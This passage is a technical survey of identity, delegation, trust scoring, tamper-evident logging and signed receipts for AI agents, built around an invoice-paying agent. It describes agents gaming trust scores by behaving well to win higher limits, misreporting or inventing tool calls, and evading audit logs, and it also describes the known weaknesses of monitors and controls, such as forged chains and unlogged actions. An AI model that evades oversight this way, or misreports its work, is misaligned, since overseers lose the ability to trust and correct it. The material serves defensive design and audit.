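**Decentralised identifiers** (DIDs) are names that lead to a document listing the owner's public keys. The owner can replace a key without changing the name, for example by using the old key to sign a statement that introduces the new one. The standard leaves many details to each implementation, and Microsoft's documents describe three different ways to make the identifier. The identity specification uses random digits, *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) derives them from the public key, and the tutorial *Trust and Identity* derives them from the agent's name and organisation. The prefix also varies by programming language, as Microsoft acknowledges, so a policy rule written for `did:mesh:*` misses agents whose names begin with `did:agentmesh:`.

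**OAuth** is the usual way to let one service act for a user on another service without the user's password. The user approves a request, and an authorisation server issues an access token with limited permissions. An extension called token exchange can record both the person who granted authority and the agent now using it. Another extension can specify a payment's amount and account. But many OAuth tokens are opaque strings that only the issuer can interpret. *The Identity Mesh* points out that such a token cannot by itself express a chain in which each holder passes on less authority than it received.

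An **agent card** is a short file that lists an agent's address, skills and accepted login methods. Cards are part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google developed for communication between agents. A publisher can sign a card to show who published it and that nobody has altered it, but the agent may still lack the skills listed. IETF's *OpenA2A AIP* (2026), a July draft that is not a formal standard, would add a verifiable identity to the card and map the agent's permissions to MCP tools.

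**The Agent Name Service** (ANS) builds on the domain name system and the certificates that websites already use. The Linux Foundation took it on as a project on 10 November 2026, with support from eleven organisations. Its seven specification documents include rules for registering new versions of an agent, auditing a public log and detecting unauthorised changes to identity records. Another Linux Foundation project, the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, can already verify ANS identities. For the bank, a name under the company's own domain is much better evidence than the text `invoice-agent`, but it doesn't show that anyone with authority to spend the company's money approved this payment.

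### From the finance director to the bank

That approval requires a delegation chain. Suppose the finance director authorises the invoice agent, which then authorises a sub-agent to make one payment:

| | Director to invoice agent | Invoice agent to sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to 5,000 euros per payment | 4,800 euros, once |
| Payee | Any account in the supplier register | DE89370400440532013000 |
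| Reference | Any open order | INV-2207 |
| Expiry | 31 December | 15 minutes from now |
| Further delegation | One level | None |

Each party signs the authority it passes on. If *a* is one link and *b* the next, the chain is valid only when

amount_b ≤ amount_a, payees_b ⊆ payees_a, expiry_b ≤ expiry_a, depth_b < depth_a

where depth is the number of further delegations allowed. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, uses a rule of the same form for risk levels, permitted models and request rates. Because depth must fall at every link, no agent can delegate forever.

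When the payment request arrives, the bank would make these checks:

1. The first signature belongs to somebody whom the company has authorised to make payments from the account.
2. The holder named in each link signed the next one.
3. Each link grants no more than the link before it.
4. The requested amount, payee and reference fit the last link.
5. No link has expired, nobody has revoked one, and the bank hasn't already paid under this authority.
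6. The caller holds the key named in the last link, which it proves by signing a fresh random number from the bank.

The bank also needs the supplier register to check the payee against the first link, so the director has to sign the register itself or file it with the bank. A hijacked invoice agent then can't authorise a payment to the forger's account, although it could still choose the wrong genuine supplier. The signatures take almost no time to check. In Zhou's tests, checking a chain with two signatures took 66 microseconds and one with five took 164.

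Microsoft's toolkit has delegation chains of this kind, but its permissions are text labels such as `read:data`. The software can check that `read:data` is narrower than `read:*`, but it can't compare numbers such as 4,800 and 5,000, so a bank needs a separate policy to compare amounts.

The second gap is more serious. If the verifier doesn't know the agent that granted a permission, Microsoft's specification requires it to skip the signature check instead of rejecting the chain. An outside bank is the verifier most likely not to know the company's agents. Each link contains a hash of the previous one, but anyone can compute hashes, so a forger could write a whole chain from scratch. A separate check in the toolkit requires every parent agent to be registered and active. The bank would need to insist on that check and have access to a registry it trusts.

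### Withdrawing authority

If the company discovers that somebody has hijacked its invoice agent, it should be able to revoke the director's link and so disable the sub-agent too. Under the IETF's *AIP* (2026), another draft, revocation reaches all child agents within a set time window. The draft is meant to limit how long an attacker can exploit a prompt injection, not to prevent one. A company may also want to revoke only part of an agent's authority, so that the agent can still read invoices but not pay them.

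According to Microsoft's tutorial, revocation spreads in five seconds or less. But after two agents verify each other, the toolkit by default caches the result for 15 minutes and reuses it without consulting the registry again. If an agent loses its authority just after such a check, the other agent could therefore keep accepting it for most of that time. The toolkit has an option that forces a fresh check, and a bank should use it for every payment.

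### A credential that a new tool invalidates

Suppose the company gives its invoice agent a web browser. Its key, SPIFFE name and OAuth token all remain valid, even though the agent can now do far more than it could when the director approved it. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation and proposes a certificate that stops working when it happens.

The idea depends on distinguishing tools from conversation, which the software around the model can do even though the model can't do it reliably. The tools determine which actions are possible, and the conversation affects which of them the agent chooses. Tools change rarely enough that requiring a new approval for each change is practical.

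The certificate contains a hash of the approved tool set:

H = SHA-256(canonical({(name_i, version_i, h_i, permissions_i)}))

Here h_i is the hash of tool *i*'s source code, and "canonical" means that everyone lists the tools in the same order and format. At each request, software recomputes H from the agent's current tools and denies access if the result differs from the value in the certificate. H changes if the browser is added or if a tool's code is replaced under the same name and version, but not when the agent receives a new message or stores a new memory.

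Hashing ten tools took 5.1 microseconds. Zhou's checks together added about 0.62 milliseconds to an MCP call, mostly for logging, and a typical call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. In 90 normal runs of a five-agent research assistant, with 630 tool calls, the system raised no false alarms. It also detected all seven staged attacks, while OAuth detected none of the six that applied to it. However, OAuth was not designed to detect new tools, and the attacks broke rules that Zhou's system was built to check. The tests show that the code works, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform against an inventive attacker.

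To check the hash, the bank has to see the company's full tool list. Zhou also tested BBS+, a signature scheme that lets the company prove selected facts about its certificate and hide the rest. Verification took 13.8 milliseconds with BBS+, instead of about 0.1.

The check's main weakness is that it relies on someone to report the agent's current tools. If the company reports them, it can add the browser and still send the bank the old list. The check is much stronger if the list comes from a gateway that the agent can't bypass, but the bank then has to trust whoever runs the gateway. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier can change the code behind it unnoticed. And if the approved list includes a tool that runs arbitrary code, the agent can write itself a browser without changing the hash.

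### Tying an operator to an execution

Binding Agent ID, the system that Lin and colleagues built, tries to prove which program ran and who was operating it. It uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a proof that this exact program gave this result, without revealing the private inputs. The agent's identifier combines a hash of its program, a hash of its configuration and an identifier for its owner, who registers it on a blockchain. (The VET framework of Grigor and colleagues has a comparable Agent Identity Document, which lists an agent's configuration and the proofs that others should demand.)

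A session starts with a camera. Software converts the operator's face into a list of 128 numbers, v_capture, and proves that it is close enough to the owner's stored list:

(v_capture · v_stored) / (‖v_capture‖ ‖v_stored‖) ≥ τ

where τ is the required similarity. The system next proves that the agent's configuration matches the registered hash. Then, for each turn of the agent loop, it proves that the model's reply came from the named provider and that the registered program processed it correctly. Each proof also verifies the one before, so the operator can't drop or reorder turns in the middle of a session.

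Lin and colleagues measured a three-turn session on an Apple M1 computer:

| Step | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's face | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

Proving the whole session took about 163 seconds, while the bank could check the final proof in less than a tenth of a second. That proving time is acceptable for an invoice due in 30 days, but a coding agent that makes 300 calls would need more than three hours at this rate. Registration on the Ethereum blockchain also uses gas, the network's unit of computation. Lin and colleagues measured 390,325 gas for registering a user, 507,763 for registering an agent, and 128,837 for updating an agent.

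In Binding Agent ID, the design by Lin and colleagues, the model runs on a remote service and the proof covers only where its reply came from. Zhou describes the design as proving the model's entire computation in about 120 seconds, and reports a proof of output similarity that is about 690 times faster to generate. The comparison is therefore with a system that Lin and colleagues did not build. Zhou also makes a fairer criticism, that a hash of the program doesn't change when the agent discovers a new tool over MCP.

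The face check deserves the most suspicion. The formula only tests whether two lists of numbers are similar, so it can't confirm that a camera has just recorded one of them. The stored list is in the agent's configuration file, and anyone who stole that file could submit the list as a new capture and get a perfect match. Preventing this would require something like a camera that signs its own images. It is also unclear how the check would work for an invoice agent that runs overnight, when nobody is there to look into the camera.

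### What a trust score measures

An agent with a valid identity and proper authority may still behave badly. Microsoft's toolkit therefore gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1000, starting at 500, and a policy can require a minimum score for an action. Microsoft also announced features in October that assess each agent's risk and can block its changes, require human intervention or shut it down (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*).

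The identity specification bases 25% of an agent's score on policy compliance, 25% on security, 20% on output quality, and 15% each on efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents. Each component is a moving average in which the newest signal counts for 10%. In Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a successful task earns full marks for output quality and policy compliance, and the sample code treats any tool call that succeeds as a successful task. With that code, paying a forger would raise the agent's score as long as the bank accepted the payment.

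Small tasks also count as much as large ones in this calculation. If all five components start at the midpoint, 21 successes in a row raise an agent's score from 500 to 700, the threshold for "trusted", so paying 21 phone bills would be enough. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* limits increases to 50 points a day and requires a week of observation before a promotion. These rules slow down an agent that behaves well only to earn a higher limit, but they don't identify it.

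The documents give different formulas for the score. The calibration guide uses four components with different weights. The *Trust and Identity* tutorial uses four other components, whose weights add up to 85%. An example on the package page for AgentMesh, the toolkit's identity component, simply adds 18 points for a compliant task. The documents also differ on inactivity. Under the specification's defaults, an agent loses two points for every hour without a positive signal. A new invoice agent left idle over a long holiday would therefore drop below 300 after about four days and lose its credentials. Under the calibration guide, the same agent would lose no points in the first week.

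The guide recommends thresholds for many actions but reports no test of whether agents with high scores later break fewer rules. A fairly simple test would record every agent's score on one day and count violations over the following month. Something other than the toolkit would have to detect the violations, since otherwise the test would partly compare the score with itself. Without such results, a score of 800 is a poor reason to raise an agent's payment limit.

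The defaults add to the problem. Microsoft's *MCP Trust Guide* sets the minimum score at 500, which is the score a new agent starts with, but the component that manages trusted peers requires 700.

A bank also has reason to be cautious because the company's own software supplies the evidence for the score. IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft from June, follows the model of credit bureaus, which collect evidence from many independent sources. A score based on reports from several banks and suppliers would be harder for one company to inflate.

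The toolkit's alarm for sudden changes in behaviour makes a more modest claim. It compares the mix of actions in the last hour, *p*, with the mix over the previous 30 days, *q*:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

and raises an alert above 0.5. Suppose 75% of the invoice agent's actions are normally reads and 25% are payments. An hour with 20% reads and 80% payments gives 0.67 and triggers the alert. One forged payment in an otherwise normal hour would barely change the result.

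### Credentials that outlive their task

An agent may receive an email token for one task and still hold it during the next, unrelated task. Anyone who hijacks the agent during the second task can also access the mailbox. Microsoft lists this among the toolkit's known gaps, since the toolkit doesn't track which keys and tokens an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends.

Automatic rotation limits the benefit of short credential lifetimes. The toolkit's credentials expire after 15 minutes by default, but each is replaced with a new one that has the same permissions, so access can last all year. An empty list of permitted resources is also a risk, because the credential then grants access to all resources.

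One remedy is to keep every credential away from the agent, as with the bank credentials. *Agent Trust Enforcement for Autonomous AI Systems* (Sharif, 2026) proposes storing credentials in a separate secrets system and checking every outgoing call. The design works alongside SPIFFE. Another remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task. The sub-agent in the example can pay 4,800 euros to one account, once, within 15 minutes. After the bank has made that payment, anyone who steals the credential can't spend anything with it.

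## Tamper-evident logs of agent actions

The bank can check the invoice agent's authority when the payment request arrives. An auditor checking the same payment eight months later depends on the company's records, which the company could have edited. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect such edits if they have kept something to compare the log with, but it doesn't prevent the edits.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

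The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each new hash also covers the one before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ H(e_i))

Here e_i is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings of bytes. Changing the amount in one entry changes its hash and every later one, so the latest hash is a fingerprint of the whole history. The drawback is that to prove one payment belongs to that history, the company has to supply a hash for every later entry. In a log of 80 million entries, that averages 40 million hashes, or about 1.3 GB.

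A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose the invoice agent's log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and entry 5 is the payment of 4,800 euros:

```
                       R8
              /                  \
          N0-3                    N4-7
         /    \                  /    \
     N0-1      N2-3          N4-5      N6-7
     /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
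    L0  L1    L2  L3        L4  L5    L6  L7
```

Each leaf is L_i = H(0x00 ‖ e_i), and each hash above the leaves is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right). The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. To prove that the payment is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry, its position and three hashes: L4, N6-7 and N0-3. The auditor then computes

L5 = H(0x00 ‖ e5)
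N4-5 = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
N4-7 = H(0x01 ‖ N4-5 ‖ N6-7)
R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N0-3 ‖ N4-7)

and compares the result with the root, R8. This is an inclusion proof.

A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to the end of the log. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had six entries, R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N0-3 ‖ N4-5). The log now has eight entries, and the company sends N0-3, N4-5 and N6-7. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If somebody had changed entry 2 in the meantime, no value of N0-3 would produce both roots.

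Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A proof for a log of 80 million entries therefore needs about 27 hashes, or 864 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Right to History* cites a 2009 paper by Crosby and Wallach that reported 3 KB of proof for a log of that size. A working proof also includes data such as the entry itself and a signature, which probably explains most of the difference. Both sizes are far smaller than 1.3 GB.

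*Right to History* introduces PunkGo, a kernel that produces a 448-byte proof for a log of 10,000 entries. Producing the proof takes 19 milliseconds because PunkGo first loads every stored hash. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a standard format for these proofs. It uses "receipt" for a signed proof about a log, whereas elsewhere in this field the word usually means a signed record of one action. Its receipt for an entry contains the size of the log, the entry's position, the path of hashes and a signature on the root. It recommends leaving out the root so that the verifier must compute it from the entry. Otherwise, poorly written software might accept a valid signature on a root unrelated to the payment.

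### Who keeps the old roots

A company that holds the log's signing key can change an entry, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. In one test of PunkGo, the tester bypassed the kernel and changed the third of five events directly in storage. Verification caught the change because the original root was still there to check against. *Right to History* concedes that somebody with full control of the machine could rebuild the whole tree, and excludes such a person from its threat model.

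Someone outside the company therefore has to hold its earlier signed roots. If the company sends its auditor a root every night, it can't change yesterday's payments unnoticed, though it can still rewrite today's. It could also keep two logs, one for the auditor and one for the bank, that each pass consistency checks. The auditor and the bank would have to compare roots to discover this, unless the company published its roots or independent witnesses countersigned each one.

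The main precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that now covers billions of the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. If a log operator shows different histories to different people, those people can detect it by comparing roots. Website owners also have a reason to search the logs for certificates that somebody else obtained in their name. A company's payment log is private, so far fewer people will look at it, and the company has to arrange for somebody to hold its roots.

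Outside copies also help detect a simpler attack, in which someone cuts off the end of the log and leaves a shorter log that is still valid. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes an open-source logging system whose verifier initially missed this attack. The verifier had caught every attack in its test suite, but the suite removed pieces only from the middle of the log. Janus can now sign a list of all the pieces it exports, and an auditor can require that signature or compare the log with a root obtained from elsewhere.

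The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has generalised the design under the name SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). In the standard, published in June 2026, an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues compare this to notarisation in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Like notarisation, registration doesn't establish that a statement is true. The IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2022), an early draft, treats Certificate Transparency as one instance of the general design. Microsoft offers such a service, with policies that can limit who may submit statements and in what format.

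*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) applies tamper-evident logging to agents. The company signs a record of each important action, and an independent custodian keeps the log. The draft states that the guarantees are void if the company is its own custodian. They also fail if the company and custodian collude, so the auditor should ask who pays the custodian and whether anyone else has copies of the log's roots.

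### Actions that never reach the log

If a company leaves an agent's payment out of the log, the inclusion and consistency proofs for the other payments still pass, because a Merkle tree protects only the entries added to it. Completeness, meaning that the log contains every action, is therefore the hardest property to establish.

Sequence numbers can expose the removal of a record that was already numbered, but not the omission of an action before numbering. In Emirdag's draft, each record's number is one higher than the last, and a gap counts as evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures the actions. However, such an attacker can drop a payment before it gets a number, and the next payment then takes that number, leaving no gap.

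Rhodes and Kang try to make unlogged actions impossible. Before each change, the only component with the necessary credentials must send a record to a separate recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement. They prove that every change has a record sealed before the change took effect, as long as no other credentials can make such changes and nobody has compromised the recorder's key.

The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting its conditions. The log can't reveal a spare bank credential, but the bank could confirm how many credentials are able to order payments from the account. Rhodes and Kang also bound the chance that an attacker gets a record past their validator when the system has in fact broken one of its guarantees:

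Adv ≤ negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The last three terms are the chances that an action is missing from the record, that the agent used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Stronger cryptography can't reduce these chances, and Rhodes and Kang don't estimate them.

Their prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. That raised the time for a single action by 65.9%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the time for a batch of 50 parallel actions by only 4.4%. A typical record of eight events took 1.1 KB after compression, so 10,000 runs a day would need about 330 MB a month. That excludes the emails, documents and tool results that an auditor would need to replay a run, which can be 10 to 100 times larger. In the tests, the validator rejected every run with a bypassed gateway or an altered record, as its rules guarantee. The prototype ran on one machine, and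 as Arslan points out, it involved no language model and didn't test whether recording and acting stay in order after a failure.

Janus follows the same order and was built to survive crashes. When an agent requests a payment over MCP, a proxy holds the request while Janus stores the proposal, the policy's verdict and any human approval in a signed log on disk. The proxy then forwards the request to the bank. A crash between these steps can leave a log entry for a payment that was never made, but it can't leave a payment unlogged. This is the better way to fail because an auditor can ask the bank about an unfinished entry but wouldn't know to ask about a payment that was never logged.

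Arslan killed the coordinating process at each step of a range of workflows, 144 times in one configuration and 81 in another, and every workflow resumed and reached the correct outcome. In a separate 72-hour test, the log survived 81,033 forced crashes without an integrity error. Switching to a backup machine was less reliable. When the main process died in the middle of writing, the backup had lost one acknowledged write in 40. If that write had authorised a payment, the money might have gone out with no record in the surviving log.

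The median delay for a checked action was 5.4 milliseconds with one workflow at a time and 65.9 milliseconds with 256 at once. Microsoft's toolkit was far faster, but its measurements didn't include writing to a disk. Arslan warns that the virtual disk in the Janus tests may have confirmed writes before storing them, so a real disk could be slower. Auditing is fast. A laptop verified a log of 100 million events in 254.5 seconds.

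Janus enforces the order only on the MCP path. Developers can also connect an agent through a software kit, in which case the agent's own program carries out the action and Janus relies on it to obey a refusal. Even on the MCP path, if the proxy crashes while forwarding a payment, it can send the request again. Janus gives each action a key that would let the bank recognise the repeat, but the proxy doesn't forward the key, so the bank would pay twice while the log showed one authorised payment.

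A complete log can also contain a wrong decision that looks right. While preparing an experiment, Arslan found that an agent could ask a person to approve a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 before the person answered, and have the approval apply to the new amount. The audit tool recalculated every verdict and found nothing wrong, since each entry was valid by itself. The first fix left five ways around it. An auditor therefore has to check the approval and the payment individually and also check that they concern the same proposal.

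PunkGo offers a weaker guarantee because it is a recorder, and in most cases the agent performs an action elsewhere and reports it afterwards. *Right to History* calls the resulting log complete because it includes every submitted action within the agent's permissions and budget. But if an agent pays an invoice and doesn't report it, the log will not include the payment.

PunkGo also doesn't log refusals by default. In one test, it logged 15 permitted actions but none of the five forbidden ones, although an auditor would probably learn more from those five. The paper argues that each attempt uses up part of the agent's budget, which discourages probing, but a forbidden attempt appears to use none of it because the kernel checks permissions before it deducts from the budget.

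| | Rhodes and Kang | Arslan (Janus) | *Right to History* (PunkGo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of recording | Before the action | Before the action, enforced only over MCP | Usually after the agent reports the action |
| Refusals in the log | Yes | Yes | Not by default |
| Typical time per action | 2.7 ms added | 5.4 ms added at low load | 1.3 ms to record a change |
| Main way to evade the log | Use a spare credential | Use a spare credential, or ignore a refusal outside MCP | Don't report the action |

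### Proposed formats for agent records

Logs from different suppliers are hard to compare unless they share a format. In late November 2026, the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed 39 related proposals, many about agents. Individuals had written all 39, and the group had adopted none. One is a notice discontinuing a scheme for agent payments. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it lapses after six months unless somebody updates it. A company that builds on any of these formats now should expect to change it later.

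Emirdag's draft, updated in October, requires one record for every action that moves money, changes a contract, opens regulated data or has similar consequences. The April version specifies hashes of the agent's input and of the outcome, a list of tool calls, and references to the policies that applied. The software makes this record after the action finishes, so, unlike with Janus, a crash could leave a payment unrecorded. The draft also uses a hash chain, and claims that the custodian's receipt gives the same structural guarantee as a Merkle inclusion proof. The receipt fixes a record's position, but checking an old record against the latest hash still requires a hash for every record in between.

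*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes keeping the whole conversation, including messages, tool results and the model's visible reasoning. The February draft, due to expire in August, gives the example of an agent whose visible reasoning differs from the reasoning that produced its actions. A log can preserve the visible reasoning for comparison with what the agent did, but it can't record reasoning that the model never wrote down.

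Investigators may need the conversation to understand why agents acted as they did. For example, if the invoice agent pays a forger, a list of tool calls shows the payment but is poor evidence of whether the agent followed a hidden instruction or misread the document.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) has each party keep its own records. For the invoice, the accounts department's software records the instruction to pay, the agent's side records the tool call and any delegation, and the bank records the request as it arrived. A shared identifier links the three. Changes in the agent's permissions get their own records, so the auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

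This helps show whether the log is complete, because a payment the company left out would still appear in the bank's records. The bank could also sign a receipt for each call. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties. Their draft, from May 2026, was due to expire in November.

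### Privacy and deletion

The invoice agent's log contains names, bank details and perhaps an employee's private message that was in the same mailbox. Data protection law can give people the right to have this information deleted, but deleting an entry from an append-only log looks the same as tampering.

One solution is to log only a hash and keep the content elsewhere, where the company can delete it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want future formats to allow this. But anyone can recover a short value from a plain hash by hashing every possible value and comparing the results. Emirdag's format removes sensitive values before signing and keeps a SHA-256 hash of each original, so that the custodian doesn't hold the raw data. If the value is a payment of up to 100,000 euros, there are only about 10 million possible amounts to the cent, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. Adding a long random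 number to the value before hashing would prevent this, but Emirdag's draft lists no field for one.

Another solution is for the company to encrypt each person's data under a separate key and, on request, destroy the key and all its backups. Nobody can then read the entry, but old proofs still work because the tree contains hashes of the encrypted data. *Right to History* leaves this method for future work. Janus supports it, but has no way to remove entries whose retention period has ended. Emirdag's draft leaves deletion to whoever runs the log.

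Deletion weakens later audits. If the company deletes the PDF that the agent read, an auditor can still prove that a payment followed a document with a certain hash, but can't replay the run to see whether the document contained a hidden instruction. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele recommend keeping conversation records for at least 12 months, but caution that retention must be balanced against collecting less personal data. Legal duties to keep logs may also limit what the company can delete.

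The proofs also reveal information. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only notices of data breaches, where a receipt shows the size of the log and therefore the number of earlier breaches. Similarly, a supplier could learn from a receipt how many payments a company has made, if the log contains only supplier payments. Even if the log contains only hashes, the times of the entries show how active the agent is.

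### Replacing signature algorithms

Emirdag's draft includes a retention class of seven years, which may be longer than a signature algorithm remains safe. If somebody learns to forge signatures in 2030, they can sign a false record and date it 2026. Existing signatures would then be poor evidence, even though they were sound when the company made them.

A large enough quantum computer, for example, could forge signatures made with widely used algorithms. Cryptographers have designed post-quantum algorithms to resist such an attack. A company can't know which algorithm will fail or when, but it can make sure its log can switch algorithms.

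To allow a log to change signature algorithms, each record has to state which algorithm signed it. Emirdag's draft does this, and lets a special log entry introduce a new key or algorithm. The custodian must keep the old public keys so that auditors can check older records. The April version requires one algorithm and leaves post-quantum algorithms to a later revision.

A new key protects only new records. To protect the old ones, the company can sign the log's current root with the new algorithm and give the signed root to its auditor. One signature covers the entire history because the root depends on every entry. A forger who later breaks the old algorithm could still sign a false payment record dated 2026, but couldn't prove that it belongs under that root.

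The company has to do this before the old algorithm fails. Janus records each key change in a part of the log signed with the previous key, so an auditor can start from the first key and follow the changes. Anyone who can forge the old key's signatures can also forge the entry that introduces the new key. The auditor would then need a root saved before the algorithm failed to tell the real log from the false one.

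The hash function may also need replacing, which takes more work. A new signature on an old root doesn't help if attackers can find two entries with the same hash. The company would have to rebuild the tree with a new hash function, using the original entries or their encrypted versions, and have the auditor check it against the old tree while the old hashes are still reliable.

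## Evidence from the services an agent calls

Suppose the company's log shows that the invoice agent requested a payment of 4,800 euros and that the policy allowed it. The bank may still have rejected the payment for lack of funds. Microsoft lists this gap among the limits of its Agent Governance Toolkit, whose audit trail records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. In Microsoft's example, a web service returns a success code with stale data, and the toolkit logs the action as allowed and executed. In May 2026 Microsoft was building a log field for the outcome and checks that run after an action.

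The company's own software would fill in that field, so an auditor would still be relying on the company. Signing the record doesn't help much either. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a signed format for the policy's verdict, the tool and the time. Such a receipt still only records the attempt to pay an invoice, and the bank is the party that knows whether it paid.

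### Receipts signed by the bank

Figuera's protocol, Sello, has each service sign a receipt for every call it receives from an agent. Figuera distinguishes the agent's owner from its operator. If the company rented its invoice agent from a software firm, the company would be the owner and the firm the operator, and the company would want to know what the agent did without relying on the firm's logs. For the invoice, the bank's receipt would contain:

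| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `agent-identifier` | A value derived from the agent's authorisation token |
| `action-type` | `tools/call` |
| `action-input-hash` | Hash of the payment request |
| `action-output-hash` | Hash of the bank's reply |
| `result-status` | `success`, `error` or `denied` |
| `timestamp` | The time according to the bank |

The bank encrypts these fields so that only the owner can read them, signs the result and publishes it in a transparency log. It gets the owner's encryption key from the signed authorisation token that the agent presents. If the software firm replaced that key with its own, the token's signature would no longer be valid.

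To reconstruct what the agent did, the company retrieves all log entries that contain the hash of its token. It checks that each entry is in the log and was signed with the bank's key, then decrypts the contents. The software firm can't forge or alter a receipt because it doesn't hold the bank's key. If someone steals the key, the bank revokes it, and owners then reject any receipt that entered the log after the revocation. Sello uses the log's clock for this because the thief could write any timestamp into the receipt.

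The receipt contains only hashes of the request and reply, which limits its value in an investigation. If the agent paid a forger and the software firm deleted the request, the company would see a successful call whose hash matches none of its invoices. It wouldn't see the forger's account number unless the bank had added that as an extra field, which the format allows.

The software firm can also avoid receipts by having the agent use services that don't issue them. An empty log could then mean that the agent did nothing or that it worked elsewhere. Figuera suggests that selected services could publish a regular signal during each session, so that a missing signal would be suspicious. But the firm could block those signals too. The log's operator could also withhold receipts. If it returned only ten of twenty, all ten would still pass every check. The company can guard against this by downloading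 the whole log or by having the bank publish to several logs.

Auditing is also harder if the company runs its own agent, because the company is then both owner and operator, and only it can decrypt the receipts. Figuera proposes encrypting them to a regulator as well, but hasn't built this. An auditor who has the token can still find and count the matching entries, and so notice if the company decrypts only some of them. This check misses payments made under a token the auditor has never seen.

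Receipts need little storage or time. Each takes up 467 bytes. On a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create one and 0.28 milliseconds to check one, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These times exclude publishing the receipt to a public log, which the bank could do after replying to the agent.

Adding receipts to a service is also easy. With the Sello package for Python, a developer adds one line above the function that handles a call. But Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero, because services have no reason to take part. Figuera hopes they will get a reason from record-keeping laws, payment networks that require receipts, or customers willing to pay more for receipts. Payment networks seem the most promising, since some of their members already sign messages to one another.

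### Signed messages that banks and sellers already use

Early versions of Open Banking, the British standard for connecting other firms' software to bank accounts, required both the banks and the connecting firms to sign all payment messages (Open Banking, *W007*, 2019). In later versions, the documentation for each operation specifies whether the request, the response or both need a signature (Open Banking, *Message Signing FAQs*). The purpose is non-repudiation, which the OpenID Foundation (2025) defines as the assurance that a key's owner cannot convincingly deny having signed something.

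A company that kept the exact bytes of such a response could show it to an auditor as the bank's own statement. The standard distinguishes the result of a request from the status of the payment, so a signed response saying that the bank has created a payment order doesn't show that the money has moved. To show that, the company would need to request the payment's status later and keep that response too.

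Sellers can also sign records through x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for web services one request at a time. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes how a server can sign an offer that states its price and, after payment, a receipt. The receipt names the web address, the payer, the payment network and the time, but it doesn't include the amount or a hash of what the server delivered. This makes it weaker evidence than the "proof of delivery" the documentation describes. The receipt also omits the transaction identifier by default, so a buyer who wants to prove the price paid would need to ask the seller to include it.

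In both systems the signed message goes to the company, which can withhold it from the auditor. Sello's public log makes that harder, which is a better argument for Sello than the claim that only Sello has the receiving service sign. Figuera makes that claim in a comparison with seven other receipt systems, but the same paper describes one of them, Signet, as letting an MCP server sign receipts with its own key.

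### Receipts from the operator's own software

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* uses receipts signed by the operator, so the bank doesn't need to cooperate. Each receipt records hashes of the call and its result, the number of results, and facts such as names and prices. The model labels each claim in its answer as, for example, a tool result, an inference or a report from an outside source, and cites a receipt. If the model reports three unpaid invoices and the receipt records five, the software flags the claim.

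The paper's test used 1,800 constructed answers in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained one of six kinds of error, with 200 answers for each kind.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as a fact | 82.3% |
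| A source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The paper reports 91% detection overall, with false alarms on 4% of correct answers and about 12 milliseconds of added delay. The best alternative, a trained classifier, detected 68% with 10% false alarms. But the six rates in the table average 87%, so the overall figure appears too high. The system also missed nearly 6% of the invented tool calls, which is odd because a receipt either exists or doesn't. People inserted the test errors by a fixed procedure, so a model's own errors may be harder to detect.

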